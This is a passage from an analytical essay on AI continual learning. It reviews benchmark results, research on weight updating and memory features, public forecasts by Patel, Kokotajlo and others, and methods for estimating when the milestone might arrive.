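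Epoch AI banned the card on September 22 and retested the leading models. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not the discovery of one trick. But finding such a trick is also a way of learning, and an employer might value an agent that did it. The ban didn't erase the progress. Epoch reports on the benchmark's page that since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best.

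These high scores don't show how much of the performance came from practice, because models have also become better at unfamiliar games in general. Epoch AI reported in October that frontier models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting of *Slay the Spire*, another card game, though months earlier they could barely win at all. The learning score is therefore better evidence of how much models gain from practice.

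Ou, a researcher at Epoch, later named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Ou didn't include Opus 5.5, which had gained 5 objectives in October, so its result may have depended on the setting. In the title, Ou described the improvement as "almost as much as humans". Epoch measures human learning as the difference between a person's first two games and their scored games. This may exaggerate human learning, because the participants knew that their first games would not count. If Ou used the same method, the newest models may be even closer to people than the title suggests.

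### How much the setup matters

Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, reviewed the first version of Epoch's test on July 31. It praised the game as a test of play but was less convinced that the test measured learning well. The auditors wrote that the test "may measure continual learning" but "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that it did not bring out the models' best performance. Agents left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors wanted Epoch to make the agents reorganize their notes regularly, warn them before the software summarized their context, and give them substantially more games.

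Epoch AI declined most of the auditors' changes. It had tried runs of 18 games and found that the extra games made little difference. It also considers keeping good notes and coping with summaries to be part of the ability it wants to measure. Estimating the most a model could learn with ideal support would require the auditors' changes, and Epoch accepts that its test probably doesn't show that upper limit. Its setup is closer to what a customer gets without much customization.

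When Epoch changed how full the context could get before the software summarized it, GPT-5.5's score moved by 13.3 percentage points, or about 2.8 of the 21 objectives. That is as large as the learning scores of most frontier models in October. When reading the July result, a forecaster should therefore put little weight on a difference of one or two objectives between models. The change between July and the end of the year is more convincing, because Epoch found that more capable models both took better notes and had higher learning scores.

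### Learning within one long task

Other tests give an agent a single long assignment. *EdgeBench*, from ByteDance Seed, the research division of TikTok's parent company, has 134 tasks that agents can work on for many hours, getting feedback along the way. The tasks include software engineering, machine learning research, optimization problems, formal proofs of theorems, and games such as *NetHack*. A human expert would need an estimated 57 hours for the average task. ByteDance Seed has released 51 of the tasks publicly.

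The researchers found that average performance over time closely follows a "log-sigmoid" curve, an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale. One simple curve of this kind is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + t₀/t),

where s is the share of the eventual improvement that the agent has achieved after t hours, and t₀ is the time it needs to get halfway. If t₀ is 8 hours, the agent has made 20% of its eventual improvement after 2 hours, 50% after 8 and 80% after 32. Each further step takes several times as long as the last.

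ByteDance Seed also reports that learning speed has doubled about every three months across generations of frontier models. In the example, an agent that learned twice as fast would be halfway after 4 hours and at 80% after 16. It would not necessarily end up at a higher level, because learning speed and final level are separate.

The curve fits the averages with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an S-shaped curve with adjustable parameters can fit almost any average that rises and then levels off, and averaging over many tasks smooths out the sudden jumps in each one. A rising score can also come from doing more work rather than from learning. An agent that tried random changes to a program and kept the best version would raise its score for hours but be no better at the next program. The doubling is good evidence that agents use long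 sessions better than they used to, but weaker evidence that they carry more experience over to their next task.

ARC-AGI-3 tests a purer kind of learning within a task. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, released it in March 2026 with 135 small interactive games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a post by the blogger ddxgz, reports the foundation's results for two leading models of the spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, on a scale where human performance is 100%.

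GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in one that uses a "Provider Adapter", EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Even the lower score is far above those from the spring. The same model's scores differed by 37 points between the two setups, which is another sign of how much performance depends on the surrounding software.

Astra's notes seem to have helped it, whereas the agents in Epoch's July test kept notes that barely helped them. Astra chose which notes to carry forward as it played. They recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand that Astra invented for the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes the notes as unusually precise and dense. However, a system could master all of these games without remembering anything from one game to the next.

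| Test | What the system does | Kind of learning | Does the test include a comparison without experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Bench* | Tens of related tasks in one environment | Across related tasks | Yes |
| EBR-bench (*Earthborne Rangers*) | Ten games with the same rules | Across attempts at one task | Yes, since July 2026 |
| EdgeBench | One assignment lasting many hours | Within a task | The learning curve alone does not provide one |
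| ARC-AGI-3 | One unfamiliar game at a time | Within a task | No, but the rules are new to the player |

Progress has been fastest on learning within a task. The first two tests are more relevant to the employee-like learning that Patel has in mind, but only one of them has published results for the newest models.

### Weight updating in published research

None of these results shows what a frontier model could do if it updated its weights. *Continual Learning Bench* did not test methods that update weights, though it expresses hope that other researchers will submit them. The published evidence on these methods comes mainly from smaller models and narrower tests.

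Training a model directly on new text teaches it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on short passages, then asked it questions without showing it the passages. It answered about 33% correctly, hardly more than before the training. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write better study material of its own, such as lists of what each passage implied. After training on this material, it answered 47% correctly. The method did not solve catastrophic forgetting, and the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it trained on new ones.

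Another approach limits forgetting by changing very few weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model of 1.3 billion weights with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which it uses for each word. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with LoRA training or training all the weights, but its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by only 11%, compared with 71% after LoRA training and 89% after training all the weights.

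In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights as it reads a long document, so that those weights hold a compressed version of the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models of up to 3 billion weights. With 128,000 tokens of text, the method was 2.7 times as fast as a standard model that looks back at every earlier token, and it predicted the text equally well. It was worse at finding one exact detail in a long document. The updates were for the document being read, so the method is more a replacement for a context window than a form of lasting memory.

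*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, proposes a broader redesign that treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Fast parts absorb what the model has just read, while slow parts change rarely and protect older knowledge. The resulting system, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion weights and did better on language tests than standard models of similar size. These results support the design for small language models, but they are little evidence of whether the model could learn a job over months.

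*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a worked example. Another copy, the student, tries the task without the example, and training moves its answers toward the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model with a hint, its answers stay close to the student's, and the weights need to change less. The model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. This agrees with the UC Berkeley comparison described earlier, where the one method that avoided a net loss worked in a similar way.

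Together, these papers make it hard to argue that catastrophic forgetting is insurmountable, but they don't show whether their results hold at larger scales. Kimi K2.5, an open model, has about a trillion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the 7-billion-weight model above. The experiments also cover only a few skills or a set of facts, with data that researchers chose and cleaned. Nobody has published a test in which a frontier model updates its weights through months of ordinary use, though AI companies may have more advanced unpublished results.

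### What companies have released

Commercially available learning features are mostly forms of external memory. One example is Anthropic's process for tidying an agent's memories between sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes another, for its coding agent, Codex. Codex's summaries of long sessions can leave out why an attempted fix failed or how a component behaves. The new option lets Astra keep detailed notes across context windows and search earlier messages and test results for anything the notes missed. OpenAI introduced it as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default within weeks.

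The feature addresses the problem Patel had in 2025 with a coding agent's summaries. It is also close to what Lambert predicted, since it improves the system around the model without changing the weights.

At least one company centrally updates the weights of a deployed model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how the company trains this model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions, and releases new versions several times a day. Each cycle of releasing a version and collecting responses took one and a half to two hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

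At least one commercial model, Cursor's, learns from use by changing its weights. But it does one narrow task with an unusually clear signal of success, and it learns the preferences of its users as a group without becoming an expert in any one customer's software.

### Months of work, messy feedback and many users

Ten games of *Earthborne Rangers* take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, and the average EdgeBench task would take an expert about 57 hours, so these tests cover one or two weeks of human work at most. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. A system can get by for a week or two with notes that keep getting longer, but over six months it has to decide what to discard, and a small mistake in its notes has much more time to cause trouble.

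Real feedback is also harder to use than a score. The video editor's client might say that a cut "feels off", praise a similar one a week later, and never mention that the January video lost viewers. The client might also be wrong. In the database task, the agent learns directly from the results of its own queries. The board game is somewhat more realistic because the agents have to discover the objectives themselves, but its rules never change or contradict each other. Success on these tests is therefore probably necessary but not sufficient for learning on the job.

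The tests also provide almost no evidence about learning from many people at once, because each one gives a single system one environment or one task. None measures whether what a model learns from one customer helps the next, leaks private information, or gives the model a habit that other customers dislike. Patel's expectation of a sudden jump in value depends on copies of a model pooling what they learn. The closest thing to that in use is Cursor's suggestions, which cover one small part of a programmer's work.

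## Who has predicted what, and for what reasons?

Patel has made the biggest revision so far to a published forecast of continual learning. In June 2025, he gave even odds that it would arrive by 2032. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason was one he had called "super implausible" eleven months earlier.

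Many of the forecasters have a stake in the subject. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Sholto Douglas is a researcher there. Anthropic has filed to go public, at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion according to Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). Their jobs may also give them access to unpublished results. Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, and his reputation partly depends on it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was running an education startup when he made his forecast. Patel's podcast carries advertisements for AI products. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, writes about AI policy.

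| Who | When | Claim | Date or probability | Route assumed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading model's weights change daily | Early 2027, in a scenario | Near-constant further training | Not yet due |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | 50% by 2032 | None specified | Open, but his later forecast implies an earlier date |
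| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same milestone | 50% by the end of 2028 | AI automates AI research | Open |
| Amodei | July or August 2025 | The problem is "not as difficult as it seems" | None | None specified | Impossible to score |
| Lambert | August 2025 | Memory will start to seem "magical" | Within 18 months | More context and computing power | Due in February 2027, but vague |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents' remaining gaps will close, including continual learning | About a decade | None specified | Open |
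| Patel | December 2025 | Companies release an early version, and human level comes later | 2026, then 5 to 10 more years | Gradual improvement | Memory features are on sale, human level is open |
| Douglas | December 2025 | "Probably" solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 | None specified | Depends on "satisfying" |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context will be "plenty good enough" | Clear "within the year" | Skill files and in-context learning | Disputed |
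| Ball | February 2026 | The gap is "more tractable than I realized" | None | In-context learning | Impossible to score |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | AI automates AI research | Open |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI research becomes fully automatic, and flexible learning soon follows | Automation slightly more likely than not in 2027 | AI automates AI research | Open |

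### What the forecasters actually said

Some of these forecasts became more confident when they were repeated. Douglas said that continual learning would "probably" be solved in a satisfying way the following year. Transformer left "probably" out of its quotation and described the remark as an explicit prediction. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, a largely AI-written page, changed the wording to "will get" and said he made the remark on the *No Priors* podcast. If Douglas meant 70% and the forecast failed, his Brier score would be 0.49, but treating the shortened version as a certainty would make it 1. The gu-log page also reports that Google DeepMind researchers chose 2026, but it names none of them, so the table omits that claim.

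Amodei's statement is even weaker as a forecast. He said that Anthropic had "some evidence" about the difficulty of the problem, but gave neither the evidence nor a date. Even if the problem is easier than it looks, solving it could take until 2032. Transformer dates the remark to August 2025, while other accounts date it to July. Both versions of the quotation put "continual learning" in square brackets, which means an editor supplied those words.

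Karpathy said that AI agents lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input, were bad at using computers and did not learn continually, and that working through all of these problems would take about ten years. The Dwarkesh Podcast published the interview on October 17, 2025 under the title "AGI is still a decade away". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) Neither the title nor the remark gives a date for continual learning in particular, which could be the first of these problems to be solved or the last.

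*AI 2027* describes one possible path. In early 2026, the leading models can finish programming assignments that take hours but are still bad at long tasks in general. By early 2027, the leading developer trains its best model almost continuously and updates the weights every day. Researchers then find a more efficient way for the model to learn from difficult tasks it has solved, and by late 2027 people talk about its many copies as a single collective. Kokotajlo called the first stage "janky" and expected better methods to replace it by mid-2027.

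*AI 2027* depicts a frontier model whose weights are updated daily by early 2027, but that date was never Kokotajlo's median for continual learning. By the time the scenario appeared, he had already pushed his median for an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, back to 2028. Daily weight updates alone would be a weak test of the scenario, because Cursor already updated its suggestion model several times a day in 2025. The important part of the forecast is that a frontier model would learn broad skills this way.

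### How much learning would be enough?

Patel wants a system that can replace a person who learns, while Mowshowitz and Lambert would accept one that does the same work by other means. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz (2025) expected, as Lambert did, that the first solutions would work differently from human learning. Neither Mowshowitz nor Lambert said how much a system must improve, or for how long, to count as a solution.

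In December 2025, Patel gave a good reason to doubt that continual learning will have a single arrival date. He compared it with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 but which developers did not "solve" that year. Models were still getting better at it five years later. If continual learning develops the same way, two forecasters who agree about the technology could give dates a decade apart because one is predicting the first convincing demonstration and the other human-level performance.

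Cost could create a similar gap between customers. In August 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* considered what happens if each customer needs a separate set of weights. Chips run a large model efficiently only when it handles many requests at once, more than 2,400 for one open model by Patel's rough estimate. A big company might produce that much traffic by itself, but a single user would not, and might get less than a hundredth of the work from the same computing power. Continual learning could therefore be practical for a bank years before it is for a freelance video editor. Small add-ons such as LoRA would avoid much of this cost if they can hold enough of what the model learns.

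### Will notes and context be enough?

Ball changed his mind because of how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled his projects. When he gives it a complex task, it looks for similar work that he or his agents have done before. It might point out, for example, that an unrelated project two months earlier went wrong because a dataset needed an unusual preparation step. A software engineer picks up that kind of knowledge over weeks on the job. Ball saw no reason to deny that the model was learning too, even though its weights had not changed.

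Mowshowitz's argument was partly about effort. He pointed out that companies invest enormous amounts in training people, and that some employees do not earn back their cost for years. Patel, by comparison, had spent about a hundred hours on his tools. Mowshowitz thought a determined team could do much better with existing techniques, for instance by giving the model a large set of Patel's earlier edits to imitate. He also suggested explaining an improvement in a code comment, as programmers do for each other, to stop a coding agent from undoing it.

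In February 2026, Mowshowitz added that developers replace their models every few months, so lessons trained into one model's weights have to be trained into the next one too, or the customer is left using an older model. Notes can simply be copied to the new model. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, made a similar point, but he also expected attempts at a hybrid, in which the system would turn what it learned in a session into a small change to the weights and the developer could test the changed model against the old one before using it.

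Patel has argued both for and against relying on in-context learning. In June 2026, he made the case for it on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He estimated that models in training learn about a million times less from each example than people do, but argued that this matters little when the results are used in billions of sessions. How well a model learns within a session matters more to users, he wrote, and that was clearly improving. If it kept improving over longer and longer periods, updating the weights might be unnecessary. In August, he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI limited to writing notes between sessions could not do whole jobs as competently as people.

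Patel's example of saxophone students who can learn only from written instructions shows the disagreement most clearly. Mowshowitz replies that with enough attempts he could write a program that plays the saxophone through a robot. He may be right, but that approach works because a wrong note is easy to detect. Nobody has such a test for whether a joke in a video will appeal to a particular audience. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore strongest for work that someone can check easily, such as most programming.

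The evidence from 2026 fits this division. The newest models used their notes to learn a board game, which has clear rules and a score, almost as well as people did. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said on November 24 that GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics "but it can't be my video editor". This is one user's judgment, so it is weak evidence about office work in general, though it is better evidence about Patel's own bet because he chose the example.

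Greenblatt takes a middle position in his 2025 reply to Patel. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning updates a model's weights. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but he sees these as differences of degree and thinks models are already improving at both. On this view, continual learning needs no new principle, though he also finds it very plausible that building on in-context learning would work better.

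Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that a fixed model cannot be enough. They say the world is far more complicated than any model of it, so an AI must keep correcting its model as it operates. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Both have an interest in this approach because they founded Oak Lab, a company pursuing it, and the interview appears on a venture capital firm's website. Curing forgetting would remove one large obstacle, but the system would still have to work out which experiences are worth learning from.

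### How fast will the research go?

In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Kokotajlo accepted much of what Patel said about current models but disagreed with him mainly about the speed of research. Kokotajlo expected AI to program better than the best people by early 2028. AI companies would then improve their algorithms faster, which would help them automate the rest of AI research and speed it up further. He thought ideas that otherwise seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive before the end of 2028.

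Patel ridiculed this argument in December 2025, comparing it to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He found it hard to believe that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover the learning algorithm that people had sought for most of a century. He also thought the argument was inconsistent with AI companies spending money to train office skills into their models in advance. He predicted that by 2030 the companies would have made significant progress on continual learning but would not have automated all knowledge work.

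Patel changed his mind after AI systems settled many open problems in mathematics during 2026, though they remained much weaker at inventing new theories. He concluded that a system can make very important discoveries without learning like a human. He thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because companies mostly want methods that work, and experiments can show which ones do. He also cites a study by METR, an independent evaluation organization, which found that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's own use of AI probably caused most of the increase.

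Doubling the speed of research would almost be enough to explain the change in Patel's dates. His 2032 date leaves six years of research from the end of 2026, and if all of it went twice as fast, it would finish at the end of 2029. But METR's figure comes from one company and covers only well-defined tasks, and Patel's 2032 date may already have allowed for some acceleration. To be confident of 2030, he needs the speedup to spread to the rest of the research or to keep growing.

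Greenblatt agrees with Kokotajlo about the order of events. He estimates that a person's brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest AI training runs would soon use 10²⁷. That is

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 human lifetimes.

An AI that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation could gain thousands of lifetimes of experience in one training run, and would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt thinks AI will probably take over AI research before it can learn this efficiently. People who agree with him on that order could still disagree about the date. His own median for the point at which "things go crazy" was around 2032.

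Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks many researchers overestimate what faster engineering will bring. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier, but doubts it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, told Patel in September that even if a model writes far more code than a person, researchers do not become a hundred times as productive, because the work the model does badly still takes time. If coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 40% remains, so the project goes only 2.5 times as fast.

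The acceleration argument also depends on researchers being able to measure progress quickly. One critic told Patel that defining the right measure is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. This measure would help researchers improve learning over hours or days, but it would help less with learning over six months, because no one can observe six months of real customers' reactions in a week. Simulated customers could shorten the wait, but only if they behave like real ones. Kokotajlo's "later that same year" is plausible for learning within a project but looks too fast for the full employee-like learning in Patel's bet.

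### Which forecasts contradict each other?

Patel and Kokotajlo disagreed in 2025, giving different medians for the same milestone. Whether it arrived by the end of 2028 would still not prove either of them right. If Patel had given a 25% chance of arrival by then and Kokotajlo 50%, an arrival would favor Kokotajlo by 2 to 1, and no arrival would favor Patel by 0.75 / 0.50, or 1.5 to 1. By late 2026, most of this disagreement had disappeared. Patel had adopted Kokotajlo's main argument, and an AI as good as the best video editors by 2030 would presumably have to learn a channel's taste as those editors do.

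Kokotajlo now has a clearer disagreement with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel interviewed both in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thinks a runaway acceleration of AI research within about three years is more likely than not, and that models' inefficient learning would then "melt away". Erdil gives this scenario a 10 to 20% chance, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50%, the acceleration is 2.5 to 5 times as likely under his forecast as under Erdil's, and its absence is 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely under Erdil's as under his. Even if Erdil is right about the acceleration, continual learning could arrive early by another route. He expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store, by the end of 2027, which would require considerable learning within a game.

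Douglas and Karpathy could both be right, even though their forecasts seem to be nine years apart, because continual learning might work satisfactorily in 2026 while reliable computer use took until 2035. Karpathy's forecast does conflict with Patel's latest one, since matching every human expert by 2030 would mean closing all the gaps on Karpathy's list. Mowshowitz also disagrees with Karpathy about pace. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he accepts that people will be improving agents for a long time, but considers many of the current obstacles "eminently solvable quickly".

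Whether Douglas contradicts Patel depends on what Douglas meant by "satisfying". Patel's December 2025 essay also predicted a 2026 release, but of an early version far below human level. If such a version counts, their predictions are almost the same. If Douglas meant an AI that learns like an employee, the public evidence is against his prediction, with less than a month left. In a 2026 podcast that Huxiu describes, Douglas compared current models to a junior team member who can work alone for a day or two. That comparison describes how long a task a model can handle, not whether it does the same task better six months later.

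Mowshowitz and Patel disagree about when continual learning will become practical and how. Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to bet that it will happen before Patel's date of 2032, although he wanted to work out the details first. He later forecast that skills and context would clearly be good enough "within the year", which means by the end of December or by February, depending on how one reads the phrase. In one sense this forecast has already failed, since Patel was still unconvinced in late November. If a company gave a whole job to a note-taking agent for six months and found it as good as an experienced employee, that would be much better evidence for Mowshowitz's view than either writer's opinion.

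### A survey with seven answers

The 2026 survey of AI safety researchers gave all respondents the same definition. Ten people responded, including graduate students and staff at research organizations, and one asked the organizers not to publish any answers. The organizers described the survey as fairly low-effort.

Seven people estimated the chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five gave less than 50%, and three of those gave less than 30%. The highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Even if the seven had been a random sample of AI safety researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such researchers who would answer below 50% would run from about 29% to 96%. The respondents were not a random sample, and few of them build frontier models, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

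The spread of answers is more informative. Respondents were given the same definition but still disagreed, perhaps because they pictured different systems. One respondent commented that continual learning was 10 to 15 years away, later than most of the forecasts in the table.

The survey also asked whether the first "transformative" AIs would be continual learners. It defined these as AIs able to do the work of most full-time jobs in the world, or work that earns more than half of all wages. Four of the six who answered put the probability above 50%, and three put it above 70%, but the highest and lowest answers again differed by 70 points. A high probability fits Kokotajlo's order of events, in which AI automates AI research first, learns flexibly soon afterwards, and then takes over most other jobs. Someone who gives a low probability must expect AI to do most of the world's work without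 learning on the job, which Patel has denied since 2025.

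## How can a date for such a milestone be estimated?

Most people who forecast continual learning gave reasons for expecting an earlier or later date, but few showed how they got from those reasons to a particular year. Several methods can be used to estimate the year, and they give very different answers even when the milestone and the evidence are the same.

### How long have people been waiting?

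The simplest method uses only the time a problem has gone unsolved. If researchers have tried for T years without success, it puts the chance that they succeed within the next t years at

t / (T + t).

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derived this formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* to fix a problem with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1 / (n + 2) chance of success. When the rule is applied to a stretch of time, the answer depends on how long each trial is taken to be. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade when each decade is a trial, but 52% when each year is.

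The repaired version works with the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Call the rate λ and suppose it is constant but unknown. The chance of getting through T years without a success is then e^(−λT), so high rates fit a long record of failure badly. If all rates were equally plausible at the start, averaging over them gives

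P(no success in the next t years) = ∫e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ / ∫e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t),

and the chance of success is the remainder. The size of the time unit no longer matters.

Everything now depends on when the count begins. The table applies the formula to continual learning from December 2026, with three possible starting dates.

| Start of the count | Years without success | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next five years | Even-odds date |
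|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting | 37 | 3% | 12% | 2063 |
| Mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared | 6.5 | 13% | 43% | 2033 |
| Mid-2025, when public interest surged | 1.5 | 40% | 77% | 2028 |

The even-odds date is always as far in the future as the starting date is in the past. A later starting date therefore gives an earlier forecast, even without evidence that the problem is nearly solved.

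The 77% estimate is not credible. In July 2025, one month after Patel's essay, the same reasoning would have given a 92% chance of success within a year, and nothing in that year came close to his standard. The rule gives such high estimates because it assumes that all rates are equally plausible, so it treats a rate between 10 and 11 breakthroughs a year as no less likely than one between 0 and 1. Eighteen months of failure is too short a record to correct for this, though decades would be enough. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does especially badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

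Counting from 1989 has the opposite problem. A constant hazard rate means that a year of work on networks with a few dozen units was as likely to produce a practical continual learner as a year of work on today's models. Most of those 37 years are probably weak evidence about the next five, so 12% looks too low.

### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, offered a way to avoid both extremes. He wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy to estimate when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. His method keeps Laplace's idea of learning from failures but adds some general knowledge about how hard ambitious research tends to be.

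The most important addition is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%, which is absurd for a major technology. If it is 1/N instead, then in Davidson's preferred version the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

To choose N, he listed 11 comparable cases of ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build. The median time to completion was 75 years. A first-trial probability of 1/76 gives even odds of success within 75 years. For continual learning, counting failed years from 1989 gives a chance of 5 / (76 + 37 + 4), or about 4%, in the next five years. Counting only one failed year since mid-2025 gives 5 / (76 + 1 + 4), or about 6%. The choice of starting date now changes the estimate by 2 percentage points, compared with 65 before.

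The forecaster must still use judgment to choose the first-trial probability, though. A forecaster who starts counting in 2025 should give the first year a probability above 1/76, because researchers by then had decades of earlier work to build on. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the five-year chance is 33%. Davidson found that this input affected his results more than any other, and he considered his evidence for it fairly weak. His 11 examples are also all successes, which makes ambitious research look faster than it is.

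His other change was to let a trial be something other than a year. In one version, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the total for continual learning was 10 researcher-years at the end of 1989, is 10,000 now, and will be 40,000 in five years. The number of trials so far is

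ln(10,000 / 10) / ln(1.01) = 694,

and the next five years will add ln(4) / ln(1.01) = 139. Putting trials in place of years in the waiting-time formula gives 139 / (694 + 139), or 17%. If effort instead grew only at its average pace since 1989, the answer would be 12%, the same as with calendar years. A surge of interest therefore counts as extra attempts in the near future, and the forecaster doesn't have to throw away the earlier record and restart the clock.

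This version assumes that doubling the total effort counts the same whether it means 10 more researcher-years or 10,000. If every researcher-year counted equally, the chance in the example would be 30,000 / 40,000, or 75%. With Laplace's 50% for the first trial, Davidson's estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 showed a similar jump, from 20% when he counted calendar years to 71% when he counted individual researcher-years. Counting percentage increases seems better for a mature problem, where most of the easy ideas have been tried, but no data show which method is better for continual learning.

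With more realistic first-trial probabilities, Davidson's central estimates for 2036 were 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers' effort and 15% counting computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He deliberately left out how capable AI systems are. In 2021, he thought this made the near-term chances too high, since systems then were far from human level. For continual learning in late 2026, the omission probably makes them too low, because models went from no gain on a board game to a nearly human one within months. The method provides a starting point for a forecast, which then needs adjusting for that kind of evidence.

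### Extending a trend

Unlike forecasts based on waiting times, trend extrapolation uses measured scores. The forecaster plots the scores against time, fits a curve, and reads off the date when the curve crosses a threshold.

On *Continual Learning Bench*, the best system of early 2026 achieved 25% of the possible improvement. Without results for newer models there is no trend to fit, so the rate of progress here is invented. The example assumes that the odds (the achieved share divided by the missing share) double every year. They start at 1 to 3 and reach 2 to 3 after a year, which raises the achieved share to 40%. Doubling the odds every year produces an S-shaped curve that slows down as it nears 100%. A straight line with the same first step would rise by 15 percentage points every year.

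| Threshold | Date on the S-shaped curve | Date on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Late 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 80% | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| 95% | Early 2032 | Late 2030 |
| 99% | Mid-2034 | Early 2031 |

On the first curve, 99% comes more than four years after 80%, so two people who agree on every measurement and on the pace of progress would still differ by that much if one counted 80% as "solved" and the other required 99%. The two curves are nearly indistinguishable until they reach 80%, so even several years of good data might not show which one to use above that level. The 80% date also depends on the pace of progress, and would be early 2028 if the odds doubled every six months or mid-2033 if they doubled every two years.

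A well-known extrapolation of this kind uses the length of tasks that models can complete, although this does not measure learning. METR estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take a person. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of interviews and research from the UK AI Security Institute, gave the doubling time in 2025 as about seven months, which implied month-long tasks by 2030. At that rate, reaching six-month tasks would take another 2.6 doublings, or about a year and a half.

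Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to build a forecast from such data and concluded that the public record could not support one without strong extra assumptions. He collected results for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Predicting ability from the computing power used in training requires figures for both in the same systems, but only seven had both a training estimate and a METR task length. Developers of closed models, whose weights are not public, had mostly stopped revealing enough to estimate the computing power, and METR had measured none of the open models in the sample.

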